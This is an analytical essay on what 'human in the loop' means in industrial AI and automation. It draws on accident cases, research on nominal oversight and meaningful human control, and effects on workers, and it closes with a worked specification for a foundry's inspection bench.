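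At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, people did intervene, with disastrous results. Elish (2019) recounts the accident in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A filter had been clogging for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The back-up supply didn't work either, because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and the control room had no indicator to show it.

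The operators couldn't read the reactor's water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded the reactor had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators knew something was wrong, but according to Elish they didn't have enough information or authority to fix it.

### The moral crumple zone

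Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote early in its report that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish asks why the valve, the missing indicator, the tank and the managers' decision to keep running received less attention than human error.

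In a highly automated system, the nearest person may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, and so protect the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. It can happen without anyone planning it.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how technical rules contribute to accidents. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which made the plane stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already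 knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of this to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. A factory's records could have the same effect. Suppose a cracked pump housing reaches a customer. The log shows which inspector clicked "accept" at 14:07, but probably not who decided to give the inspector 27 seconds per housing.

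The concept has limits. Elish interprets a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mainly in the United States, and sets legal liability aside. Operators also aren't always blamed. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the problem before it became public, and the technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can be a good design on balance and still be unfair to its operators.

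Having somebody answerable does little by itself to justify the design. Methnani and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which means acting to prevent harm, from accountability, which means giving an account afterwards. Naming an inspector makes a system safer only if the inspector can act to prevent harm; otherwise, it mainly settles in advance whom to blame.

### How a person can make a weak system look acceptable

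Green's larger complaint is that the promise of oversight can stop people from examining the system. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, from draft laws to court rulings. The least demanding restricted only decisions made solely by a machine. Others stressed that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest required "meaningful" human oversight without defining it. Green argues that because people often can't do what these policies expect, the policies give false reassurance and shift accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

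Officials can then promote an algorithm for its accuracy and play down its role when people object. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Industrial developers can reason the same way with better intentions. The Silverline team tolerated its model's errors because an operator would check what the model flagged, although that operator now looked at the cooker hoods far less often.

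Green says that much of this analysis also applies outside government. Human oversight is easier to test in a factory than in a court, because a foundry can put a housing under pressure to see whether it leaks, while there is no simple test of whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score. The foundry can therefore show that the oversight works before adopting the system, as Green wants agencies to do. Green also wants the public to review and approve that evidence. Few manufacturers would agree to this, though a customer or a works council could ask to see the results.

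*Human oversight of AI*, a review in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to see AI used, but finds that the effect on risk remains uncertain. People assume that they can ask that person for an explanation or persuade them to change a decision, and that somebody will be accountable. Even a person whose role is purely symbolic can make the technology feel more familiar, like the picture of a bank card on a phone.

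Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that the presence of a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, although the AI's accuracy mattered more to them than anything else. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people rated a tool that analysed political speeches as more accurate when humans helped to validate its output. Learning that those humans were data journalists did not raise the ratings further. Some participants doubted that anyone could judge politics objectively, so the result may not apply to inspecting metal for cracks. Still, it suggests that people can respond to the presence of a human without giving extra weight to that human's expertise.

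Neither study involved people who buy or run factory systems. Manufacturers can ask suppliers for error rates, and operators soon learn how often a tool is wrong, so the phrase "human in the loop" may reassure them less. It may matter more to investors, customers and politicians, who never see the production line. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal researcher Johann Laux says that trust in a human overseer is misplaced if the overseer is ineffective. A company that advertises its human in the loop without checking whether the person helps is therefore asking people to trust oversight that may not work.

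### Testing for fictional oversight

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the worst case "fictional human oversight". A person appears to supervise the system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement, for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or an incentive to look closely. The term means much the same as nominal oversight, but puts more emphasis on how an organisation can drift into it. After months of good recommendations from the system, staff begin to confirm them without scrutiny, while the records still show that somebody reviewed every decision.

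They propose that companies test what a reviewer can do instead of citing the reviewer's presence. A company would set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, give reviewers the original evidence, and name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system. It would also decide in advance which failures would make it stop using the system. Then it would measure how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule or escalate a recommendation, and how many planted errors they find.

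The planted errors are the most useful of these measures because approval rates are ambiguous. If the foundry's inspector approves 98% of the model's verdicts, the model may be excellent or the inspector may have stopped looking. Suppose an engineer slips in 20 cracked housings falsely marked "sound". If the inspector finds 18, the high approval rate probably reflects a good model, but if the inspector finds only three, the foundry should stop presenting that person as a safeguard.

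Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is. Their proposals also cost money. Laux describes the cheap alternative, in which a company hands the overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to record that it has given instructions. Laux says that finding out whether the instructions work requires testing the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. For visual inspection, expense is a weak excuse for skipping the test, because a foundry could plant 20 cracked housings in an afternoon.

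### Meaningful human control

If being in the loop is too weak a standard, one candidate to replace it is "meaningful human control", which governments and campaigners have called for in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase a philosophical definition meant to cover civilian systems too. They argue that presence is not enough, because someone can be present and able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters most. They propose two conditions, both necessary.

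The first is *tracking*. A system's behaviour must respond to changes in the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and in the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results on its test photographs, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. The foundry's model could fail in the same way if most of the cracked housings in its training photographs came from the night shift, under a yellower lamp. It would then detect the lamp's light instead of cracks, and an inspector who reviewed only its flags might never find out.

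The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. They must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. If an operator, through no fault of their own, couldn't have understood the system, responsibility may trace back to its designers or others upstream. At Three Mile Island, responsibility would trace back beyond the control room operators to the people who designed a panel without the right indicators and the managers who ignored the filters.

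| Person | What tracking would require | What tracing would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The machine stops or slows when the operator sees a danger its designers didn't foresee | The operator knows which faults the model tends to miss and accepts responsibility for decisions within the job |
| Engineer | The thresholds reflect the harm an escaped crack can do, and the model responds to cracks, not lighting | The engineer knows what the training photographs left out and answers for the decision to install the model |
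| Employer | Output targets give way when they conflict with safety or health | A manager understands what the system demands of workers and answers for the staffing and the pace |

A system doesn't have to satisfy every row. For meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant reasons of some human, who could be a designer or a legislator, and to trace back to at least one person. A robot that stops by itself because its engineers thought carefully about collisions can therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. A system can also fail both conditions even when an operator is in the loop.

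Under this account, the operator also has duties, including checking whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. Designers, in turn, have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. A supplier who sells a foundry a sealed box with an "accept" button would fail in that duty, whatever the contract says about human oversight.

The account doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whose reasons count. The Belgian warehouse software that planned routes for speed and ignored weight tracked the employer's interest in output well but the pickers' interest in protecting their backs badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague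 and contested in law. An employer could also abuse the words "in a position to understand" by handing an operator a 400-page manual and claiming that the operator could have understood all of it.

### What the role does to the worker

An arrangement can catch errors and still harm the workers who catch them, for example by eroding their skills. Elish notes that the two junior pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and that loss of skill may have been a main reason they couldn't recover from the stall. Tulip presents a similar development in factories as a benefit, promising that an assistant lets an employee on day 1 solve problems "with the accuracy of a Day 1000 veteran". But the worker who noticed the waxy material presumably knew how it normally felt. If new employees never need that kind of knowledge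 to do the job, the factory may eventually have nobody who knows enough to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

The worker may also be training a replacement. Tulip writes that every click on "Override" goes back into the system and improves the AI, and foresees fewer people staring at parts and more people "training agents to do it for them". Tan and Hoffmann raise the ethical question of using professionals' output to train a model that may then replace them. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop later. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and thought companies could then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. If a company thinks this way, the better the overseer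 does the job, the sooner the job ends. The company may have good reasons, but it shouldn't tell workers that the role guarantees it will always need them.

Whether the work is meaningful depends on which tasks are left to the person. AVEVA's article predicts that operators will spend less time approving routine actions and more time setting acceptable limits, and that they will work across several disciplines. That would be a more interesting job for those who get it. Tulip says its approach turns the operator "from a button pusher into an investigator", because the system explains which results are uncertain. That description could fairly apply to an inspector who has time to examine a doubtful casting, but not to one who has 1,000 flags to review each shift.

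Workers have reason to worry about monitoring too. Tan and Hoffmann list surveillance among the fears of workers and works councils, along with privacy and replacement. Proper oversight can add to the monitoring. To check whether oversight is real, Kasneci and Kasneci would measure how long reviewers take and how many planted errors they miss, but a manager could also use these figures to rank inspectors. A foundry could reduce the conflict by reporting results only for the whole team, as one warehouse company did with its productivity targets, or by agreeing with workers not to use the figures for discipline.

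Then there is responsibility without authority. Manufacturing Today describes an AI system that works through production plans and supplier problems overnight and leaves a long queue of recommendations for the morning. Requiring a person to approve each one, the article argues, can simply transfer the risk from the automated decision "to an overloaded employee". Suppose there are 300 recommendations and the employee has two hours before the line needs answers. That leaves

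7,200 seconds / 300 = 24 seconds

for each, including the few that could ruin a week's production. The employee can't hire help, reduce the queue or change what the AI sends, but does have to sign. Here the answerability that was supposed to make the design acceptable becomes an objection to it.

### What a person is still good for

Manufacturers still have reason to keep people in the loop, because designers can't foresee every combination of faults. Elish notes that most accidents involve combinations that nobody anticipated. A person can notice something the system has no category for. Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, although Green considers this the exception. The evidence from factories is mostly anecdotal, such as the account of the senior operator who went to check a falling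 pH before the ordinary alarm sounded. Rare catches are hard to study, so the shortage of measurements is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

Companies can also reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. Manufacturing Today recommends sorting decisions by their consequences, how easily someone can reverse them and how uncertain the AI is. A small stock adjustment could go ahead automatically, while a change to a production recipe would wait for a person. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly suggest automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel.

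If people have fewer decisions to approve, they can spend more than 24 seconds on each. But somebody has to decide first which decisions need approval, and the risk of an action can depend on when it happens. Stopping a machine does no harm during a planned changeover but may ruin the batch halfway through a time-sensitive process. Most of the people quoted in the article work for companies that sell the technology, and none of them gives figures showing that the approach reduces errors.

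Methnani and colleagues offer a more flexible version called variable autonomy, in which a person can take over some or all parts of a system and hand them back as conditions change. They worry that equating oversight with human presence may also prevent useful automation by keeping people where they contribute nothing. Manufacturing Today adds that a system should lose authority automatically when its data deteriorates or it meets unfamiliar conditions. This would return control to a person at the most difficult moment, as happened to the pilots of Flight 447. An operator therefore needs regular practice and enough warning to understand the situation before acting.

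Control can matter to workers even when it catches no errors. The apprentices who wanted to press a button before a machine started helping them were asking for a say in their own work, and nobody had to show that the button improved quality. The same is true of an operator who wants to set the pace of a robot. This is a good argument for giving workers control, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe, so a supplier shouldn't use it in place of a safety argument.

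### Could another machine do it better?

The AI alone beat the Siemens workers who had only its score, which raises the question of why a human should be the overseer. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks this question from the standpoint of operations management, arguing that a human overseer may be ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager, whereas a program with fixed limits behaves predictably. Salgado-Criado would first define what the oversight has to achieve, then choose who or what performs it by comparing speed, reliability, cost and precision. If neither people nor machines are better on every measure, a combination may work best.

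Salgado-Criado also denies that accountability requires a human to make the decision. No person decides when a lift's doors close, but if the lift injures passengers, we can still hold the manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user responsible. This is a strong argument against putting an inspector in the loop mainly to have somebody to blame.

The foundry's model misses ten cracked housings a shift, and the inspector never sees them. A second model could check all 9,415 unflagged housings. If it detected 90% of cracks and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would find nine of the ten. If it were trained on the same photographs and missed the same kinds of crack, it might find none. At the first model's 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 470 more sound housings. If the inspector had to review the second model's flags too, they would have about 27 seconds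 for each flag, down from 49.

A pressure test would be a better check than a second model or a tired inspector, because it detects leaks in a completely different way. Someone would still have to choose the pressure, decide what counts as a leak and notice when the gauge drifts. Salgado-Criado accepts that companies have to set acceptable operating ranges for AI and revise them with experience. People therefore keep a role in command and design even if nobody reviews individual castings.

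The lift is a less convincing model for AI that learns or acts in new situations. Methnani and colleagues point out that people can oversee a predictable system without being in its loop, because they know how it will behave, but AI can behave in ways its designers didn't expect. Holding the manufacturer responsible after an accident is fairer than blaming the operator, but it doesn't stop the accident, so an unpredictable machine still needs a person or a mechanism to catch its errors.

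Salgado-Criado compares the dispute to one in democratic theory, between those who judge a decision by its results and those who also care whether the right people made it. Results are nearly all that matters when checking castings for cracks, and few people would object to a machine that found more cracks than an inspector. But it also matters who decides to move the inspector to the packing area. A second program might confirm that the first applied its rules correctly, but an inspector with a bad back needs to reach someone who will listen and can change the rota.

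## Why has no single meaning prevailed?

The foundry's manager can truthfully say that there is a human in the loop whether or not anybody listens to the inspector with the bad back. This vagueness causes trouble for anyone who has to build, staff or check a system, yet nobody has managed to settle the phrase's meaning or replace it. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true. They lead to different predictions about what would happen if everyone at the foundry had to drop the phrase and say exactly what they meant.

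| Explanation | What should happen once people spell out what they mean |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguity: disciplines use the same words for different things | The disagreement ends |
| An essentially contested concept: people disagree about a value | The disagreement continues, though people understand it better |
| A boundary object: a loosely defined thing lets groups cooperate without agreeing | Cooperation gets harder, at least for a while |
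| Strategic vagueness: loose wording serves people who sell or buy systems | Somebody who gains from the phrase avoids spelling it out |

### The same words in different trades

*The Human in the Loop in Automated Production Processes* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2023) says the phrase probably first appeared in human factors and control engineering, and cites work from the early 1960s. The phrase is also used in machine learning, simulation and data analysis. In simulation, it means that a real person takes part in a simulated process, because a computer model can't reproduce how unpredictably people behave. In data analysis, the human in the loop sorts out problems in the data. Researchers on cyber-physical systems have probably come closest to a definition that suits production.

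Fröhlich and colleagues found that many papers have "human-in-the-loop" in their title but hardly any define it. Writers also differ on who the human is. On sites where automated vehicles move materials, it could be a foreworker, a fleet coordinator, somebody working nearby or the driver of a semi-automated vehicle. In the inspection of die-cast parts, it is mostly the worker in charge of quality control.

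Ambiguity is only part of the problem, and that part would be easy to solve. A data scientist who uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean labelling and a lawyer who uses it to mean approving could each say so. Much of the confusion over the six roles in manufacturing comes from this ambiguity. Engineers have tried to reduce it by adding the term "human-in-the-mesh" for people who plan and manage production, but "human-in-the-loop" kept all its other meanings.

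Some differences seem to go deeper. In *Cyber-physical Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg (2025) reviewed socio-technical research on such systems, which treats technology and the organisation of work as one system. They then checked their findings in interviews with industry experts. The experts agreed with the literature on some points and differed fundamentally on others. The reviewers concluded that this literature offers researchers new ways to look at the person in the loop, but needs more development before industry experts can use it effectively.

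If ambiguity were the only cause, we would expect the two sides to converge once each had heard what the other meant. They didn't, but this is only mild evidence against ambiguity, because the experts may have understood the ideas and found them impractical. A better test would be to describe ten arrangements to operators, engineers and managers without using the phrase "human-in-the-loop", and ask whether each one gives the person enough say. If they agreed, their earlier disagreement was mostly about words.

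### A dispute about a value

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described disputes that continue after everyone has explained what they mean. Two people who argue over whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree about the words and can examine the paint. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about what counts as one, and both may have good reasons.

The philosopher Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team has its own style. One bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. They all developed their styles by imitating the same admired players of the past, and each believes it carries on what was best in them. Supporters can point to real merits in their team's play, but no general rule decides whether speed matters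 more than direction. The argument over which team plays best never ends, but it may raise the standard of play because each team has to win over the others' supporters.

Gallie drew seven conditions from this. The first five define an essentially contested concept, and the last two distinguish it from a term that is merely confused, where people use one word for two different things. The table applies the conditions to "human in the loop" and to "human-centric", the word Industry 5.0 uses for its aims.

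| Gallie's condition | "Human in the loop" | "Human-centric" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The term credits somebody with a valued achievement | In policy and marketing, yes; in a control diagram, no | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as knowledge, time and authority | Yes, such as well-being, autonomy and inclusion |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
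| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes | Yes |
| People know that others use the term differently, and defend their own use | Seldom, since few writers define it | Sometimes |
| Everyone accepts the authority of an original example | No | Partly: many writers start from the same 2021 European Commission report |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the original achievement | Unclear | Unclear |

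By these conditions, "human in the loop" is more confused than contested, mainly because its users don't share an example. A control engineer might think of the operator who kept a tank's level steady by hand, while a machine-learning researcher thinks of an expert labelling photographs. Neither has any reason to accept the other's example as the original, so in Gallie's terms they aren't arguing over the same concept.

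"Human-centric" comes closer. Hermawati, Correa and colleagues (2024) couldn't find a consistent definition of the word, so they set out to write a clear one in *Defining human-centricity in Industry 5.0*. They collected statements from 30 publications and grouped them into eleven themes, including physical and mental well-being, workers' control over their work and data, inclusive workplaces, and workers' involvement in design. Even picking out the statements took judgement. When two researchers did it separately for the same three papers, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

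The themes show what people include in the word, but they don't establish which theme should take priority when two conflict. For example, when the software moves a tired inspector to the packing area, the manager calls it human-centric because it protects the inspector from fatigue. The inspector disagrees because nobody asked. They understand each other, and both can find support among the eleven themes. They would still disagree about the move if the foundry stopped using the word.

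Gallie didn't think every such contest was worth having. He allowed that competition between rival uses could frustrate the activity everyone valued, or do too much harm in other ways. Before the next shift starts, a foundry's managers have to settle who may stop the line, so they can't leave the argument over human-centric work open for years, as academics can.

### Engineering papers in which nobody has a say

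People can defend one use of a term against another only if they know both exist, and some engineers may never have considered whether workers should have a say. Briken and colleagues (2023), in *Industry 5 and the Human in Human-Centric Manufacturing*, reviewed 34 papers on warehouse technology and rated how far each included people. They rated people as the primary focus of only two papers. Ten included people only when introducing the problem, and four left them out.

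The reviewers then coded the papers' assumptions about workers. The papers described the human as a "collaborator" or a "service", and one simulation represented the worker with a smiling emoji. None of the coded passages gave workers a say in decisions. The papers presented technology as an asset to the process, the worker and the firm that runs around the clock without maintenance. They described people as an asset less often, and only for maintaining the technology. Far more often, they treated workers as fallible, vulnerable or in the way.

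This result is less damning than it sounds, because Briken and colleagues selected papers about warehouses, not papers that claimed to be human-centric. Several dealt with topics such as how radio signals travel between people and robots, where one wouldn't expect a discussion of workers' rights. The coding also depended on the reviewers' interpretations, although they checked them against each other's. The review still shows fairly well that an engineer could read a good deal of this research without meeting the idea that a picker might refuse an instruction.

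Briken and colleagues contest what the human's role should be, but most of the papers they reviewed leave the question out rather than defend a rival view. This counts against treating the whole dispute as essentially contested.

### Working together without agreeing

Loose meanings can also be useful. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how environments shape evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, patrons and university administrators, who had other reasons for taking part. Together they still built a successful research museum, and Star and Griesemer concluded that people don't need consensus to cooperate or to do their work well.

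They gave two reasons for the museum's success. One was the use of what they called boundary objects, which each group can use in its own way but which keep a common identity across all the groups. A boundary object is loosely structured when groups share it and tightly structured when a single group works with it. For example, a collector and a theorist could be interested in a particular species of bird for different reasons, but both would know which bird they were talking about. The other reason was standard methods. Grinnell set exact procedures for collecting and looking after specimens, so that an amateur could contribute something scientifically useful without sharing his theories.

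In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that most uses of the boundary object concept concentrate on its flexibility. People who borrow the concept often forget that a boundary object also has to meet the groups' needs for information and fit how they work, and that people have to move back and forth between the loose shared version and the tighter local ones.

The foundry's existing record of each doubtful housing, with its photograph, score and verdict, could pass this test. The inspector uses it to decide where a casting goes, the engineer takes a training label from it, and the manager uses it to count scrap. They don't have to agree about what AI is for, as long as they all fill in the same fields. The fault reports at the detergent factories were similar. Managers hoped to find a single best practice in them, while some operators wanted to see how colleagues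 had solved a problem.

"Human in the loop" is flexible enough for different groups to use, but they usually don't recognize that they mean different things by it or translate between those meanings. Two departments can both put the phrase in a project plan and never find out that one expects an approver and the other expects someone to label photographs. To show that the phrase itself helps, a researcher would have to find a project in which people knew they understood it differently, translated between their versions and got on with the work. The workplace studies can't show this because they didn't examine the phrase.

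It is also unclear who is cooperating willingly. *Boundary Objects*, an online introduction to the concept, notes that Star and Griesemer contrast it with other ways of dealing with conflicting interests, such as coercion and silencing. A picker who follows every instruction because refusing could get them fired is not cooperating in their sense. Star and Griesemer admit to a "managerial bias" in their study, which covers the museum's director and sponsor in far more detail than its collectors. Research on factories has the same weakness, and from a manager's position it can be hard to tell whether workers agree or are just keeping quiet.

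### Who gains from the vagueness

A vague meaning helps suppliers, because a precise promise is easier to break. If a supplier says that an inspector will have 45 seconds to examine each doubtful casting, a customer can time it, but the customer can't easily disprove a claim that a human stays in the loop. Buyers gain too, because they can use the same phrase to reassure their workers, customers and perhaps a regulator, and decide later how many people to keep.

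There is some evidence that organisations adjust their wording to their audience. The Austrian employment service did so when people objected to its algorithm, and some middle managers did so when introducing collaborative robots.

None of this shows that anybody keeps the meaning vague on purpose. Showing that would require a company's internal documents as well as its brochures. If a company promised "human oversight" in its brochure but allowed one person for 30 robots and two seconds per decision in its staffing plan, it would have known the details and chosen to leave them out. Without such documents, a company's benefit from a vague phrase is weak evidence of intent, because the company would benefit just as much if its marketing staff had never thought about the wording.

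Two facts count against strategic vagueness as the main explanation. Academics with nothing to sell leave the phrase undefined just as often, and Plus One Robotics, a vendor, has published its intervention rate and response times, presumably because a fast remote service is part of what its customers pay for. Strategic vagueness can help explain why some companies keep using a loose phrase, but the phrase was already loose before they adopted it.

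### The job changes and the name stays

Even if everyone agreed on a definition this year, it might not fit the work for long. Many of the 18 senior practitioners interviewed in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop as confidence grew, but some worked under rules that slowed that change. A bank required a person in the loop for every AI system. In defence, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do. The practitioner who explained this law thought it would change quickly in an active conflict.

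People can also become more confident in a system than the evidence justifies. The consultant who hoped to "incrementally release the human" described engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a test environment, the vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and a fail-safe shut it down. The consultant concluded that the engineers' mistake was skipping the method, not pursuing autonomy.

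These practitioners were talking about AI in software engineering. Orla Daly, chief information officer of the training company Skillsoft, gives a similar account of factories in *Future of manufacturing still depends on human judgment*, a 2026 article in Smart Industry. She writes that in many industrial environments the worker's role is beginning to shift from in the loop to on the loop, but she doesn't say how many factories have made this change. She also reports a Skillsoft survey in which only 9% of individual contributors and 12% of leaders said their organisation had comprehensive AI governance, though Skillsoft sells training and so has an interest in finding such gaps.

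The two accounts use the same words for different changes. For Daly, a worker "in the loop" carries out the process and makes the decisions, as in Kaber and Endsley's older usage, and moves "on the loop" when AI takes over some of the execution. For the bank, an employee "in the loop" approves what the AI suggests, so moving "on the loop" would mean no longer approving each suggestion. An engineer and a banker could therefore agree that their industries are moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", even though the engineer's workers would end up roughly where the banker's employees start.

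A single factory can also keep the phrase while the job shrinks. Suppose the foundry begins by having the inspector approve every verdict. With 10,000 housings in an eight-hour shift, that allows

28,800 / 10,000 = 2.88 seconds

for each, which is hopeless, so the foundry soon sends the inspector only the 500 doubtful ones, about one a minute. Two years later a better model is unsure about only 50, or one every ten minutes or so. The inspector has gone from deciding on every housing to deciding on 5% and then 0.5% of them, and the company could have described all three arrangements as human-in-the-loop.

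AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, make it harder to say what counts as one decision. If an agent reschedules an order, books the furnace and buys more aluminium, a manager could approve each step or only the finished plan. Both would put the manager in the loop, but a manager who sees only the finished plan may see it after the agent has bought the aluminium.

### Attempts to fix the meaning

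Fröhlich and colleagues want clear definitions for Industry 5.0. They think that working out the human-in-the-loop concept would help designers in cases with few loops, such as quality control, or where people intervene only occasionally. They are less sure that it would help with closer teamwork between people and robots, which is hard to draw as loops. Tying a definition to Industry 5.0 is also difficult, because *Human in loop*, a review of smart manufacturing, finds no general agreement on what separates an Industry 4.0 system from a 5.0 one.

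Maturity models place a company on a scale instead of defining "human-in-the-loop". Liu (2026), in *From automation to symbiosis in Industry 5.0 manufacturing*, proposes a cube whose three axes measure how well a company manages its data and models, designs jobs around them, and governs them. A factory with excellent models but powerless workers would score high on the first axis and low on the second. Workers have little scope to challenge or override the AI at low maturity, and clear rights to do both at high maturity. Liu presents the cube as a basis for discussion and says it has not yet been validated.

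Asking about override rights is more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop. But the cube assumes that giving inspectors more discretion is more mature, and a manager who values consistent decisions over an inspector's discretion would disagree. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* avoids this by not treating higher levels as better in themselves. The same researchers had earlier published a five-level maturity model, but gave it up because a single scale hid too many differences between organisations. They now look at whether a company's checks match the authority it gives to AI. This approach leaves companies free to differ, but an inspector can't use it to judge whether a particular arrangement is fair.

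Neither approach defines who may do what in day-to-day work. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in more technical guidance. Catalogues of design patterns explain how to add a person to a machine-learning system but generally not how to assign authority at each stage. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists outcomes to aim for and is deliberately not a checklist. Guides to running machine-learning systems include reviewers and approvers but don't specify who may override an output, or on what evidence.

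### A specification for the casting line

The foundry could fill that gap by writing down what it expects of the person at the bench. This version assumes that about 500 housings a shift score between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Item | What the foundry specifies |
| --- | --- |
| Person | A trained inspector at the bench on every shift, with a named deputy |
| Decision | Whether each housing that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 goes on or gets remelted |
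| Information | The housing itself, a lamp and the photograph; the model's score appears only after the inspector has recorded a first judgement |
| Time | 45 seconds per housing on average, and up to five minutes for any one of them |
| If nobody decides | The housing waits; the bench holds 40, and the conveyor stops when it is full |
| Authority | The inspector's verdict is final for that housing; after three similar cracks in a row, the inspector may stop casting without asking |
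| Protection | Rejected housings and stoppages don't count against the inspector's output target |
| Outside the role | Cracked housings that score below 0.1, which the pressure test has to catch |
| Changes | The engineer proposes new thresholds, the inspector comments and the quality manager decides |
| Check | Once a month, an engineer adds 20 housings of known condition and reports the result for the whole team |

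At 45 seconds each, 500 housings take six and a quarter hours, so the inspector has time for breaks. With nobody at the bench, 40 places fill up in about 38 minutes, which is enough to cover lunch.

The time limit matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a dirty lens doubles the number of doubtful housings to 1,000. Without a specification, the inspector would probably hurry, having under 29 seconds for each. With one, housings arrive faster than the inspector can examine them, so the bench fills in a little under an hour and the conveyor stops. The lost production gives the foundry manager a strong reason to have somebody clean the lens.

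People can understand the table without knowing what "human in the loop" means, and it would settle most disagreements that come from the term's ambiguity. It shows that the inspector handles exceptions, doesn't approve every verdict and isn't responsible for a hairline crack that scored 0.01. A data scientist can see that the inspector's verdicts don't retrain the model unless the foundry adds a row saying so. If a cracked housing reaches a customer, the foundry can check whether it ever came to the inspector's bench and how long the inspector had to examine it.

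Other disagreements would become disputes over the table's entries. The manager may think that 45 seconds is generous, while the inspector wants a minute. The quality manager makes the final decision on thresholds, but the inspector may believe that somebody who handles castings all day should be able to vote on them as well as comment. The table also doesn't cover whether sorting doubtful castings for six hours is a good job, or whether the foundry should promise to keep that job when the model improves. A more precise table would make these disputes about values easier to see, but it wouldn't settle them.

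Writing down who has authority doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, either. Suksakul and colleagues studied the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot and interviewed eight AI experts. They found that people negotiated authority as they worked, based on expertise, the task and how far they trusted the output, and often went beyond their formal roles. A new inspector who is allowed to stop the casting machine may still look to the operator for approval first. The foundry would have to check whether inspectors ever use that right, and what happens to them when they do.

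The table could also help a buyer judge a supplier. A supplier who can't fill in the time row may never have thought about it, and a conversation with the inspector might be enough to fix that. If the supplier knows the figure but refuses to put it in the contract, the vagueness is more likely to be strategic.
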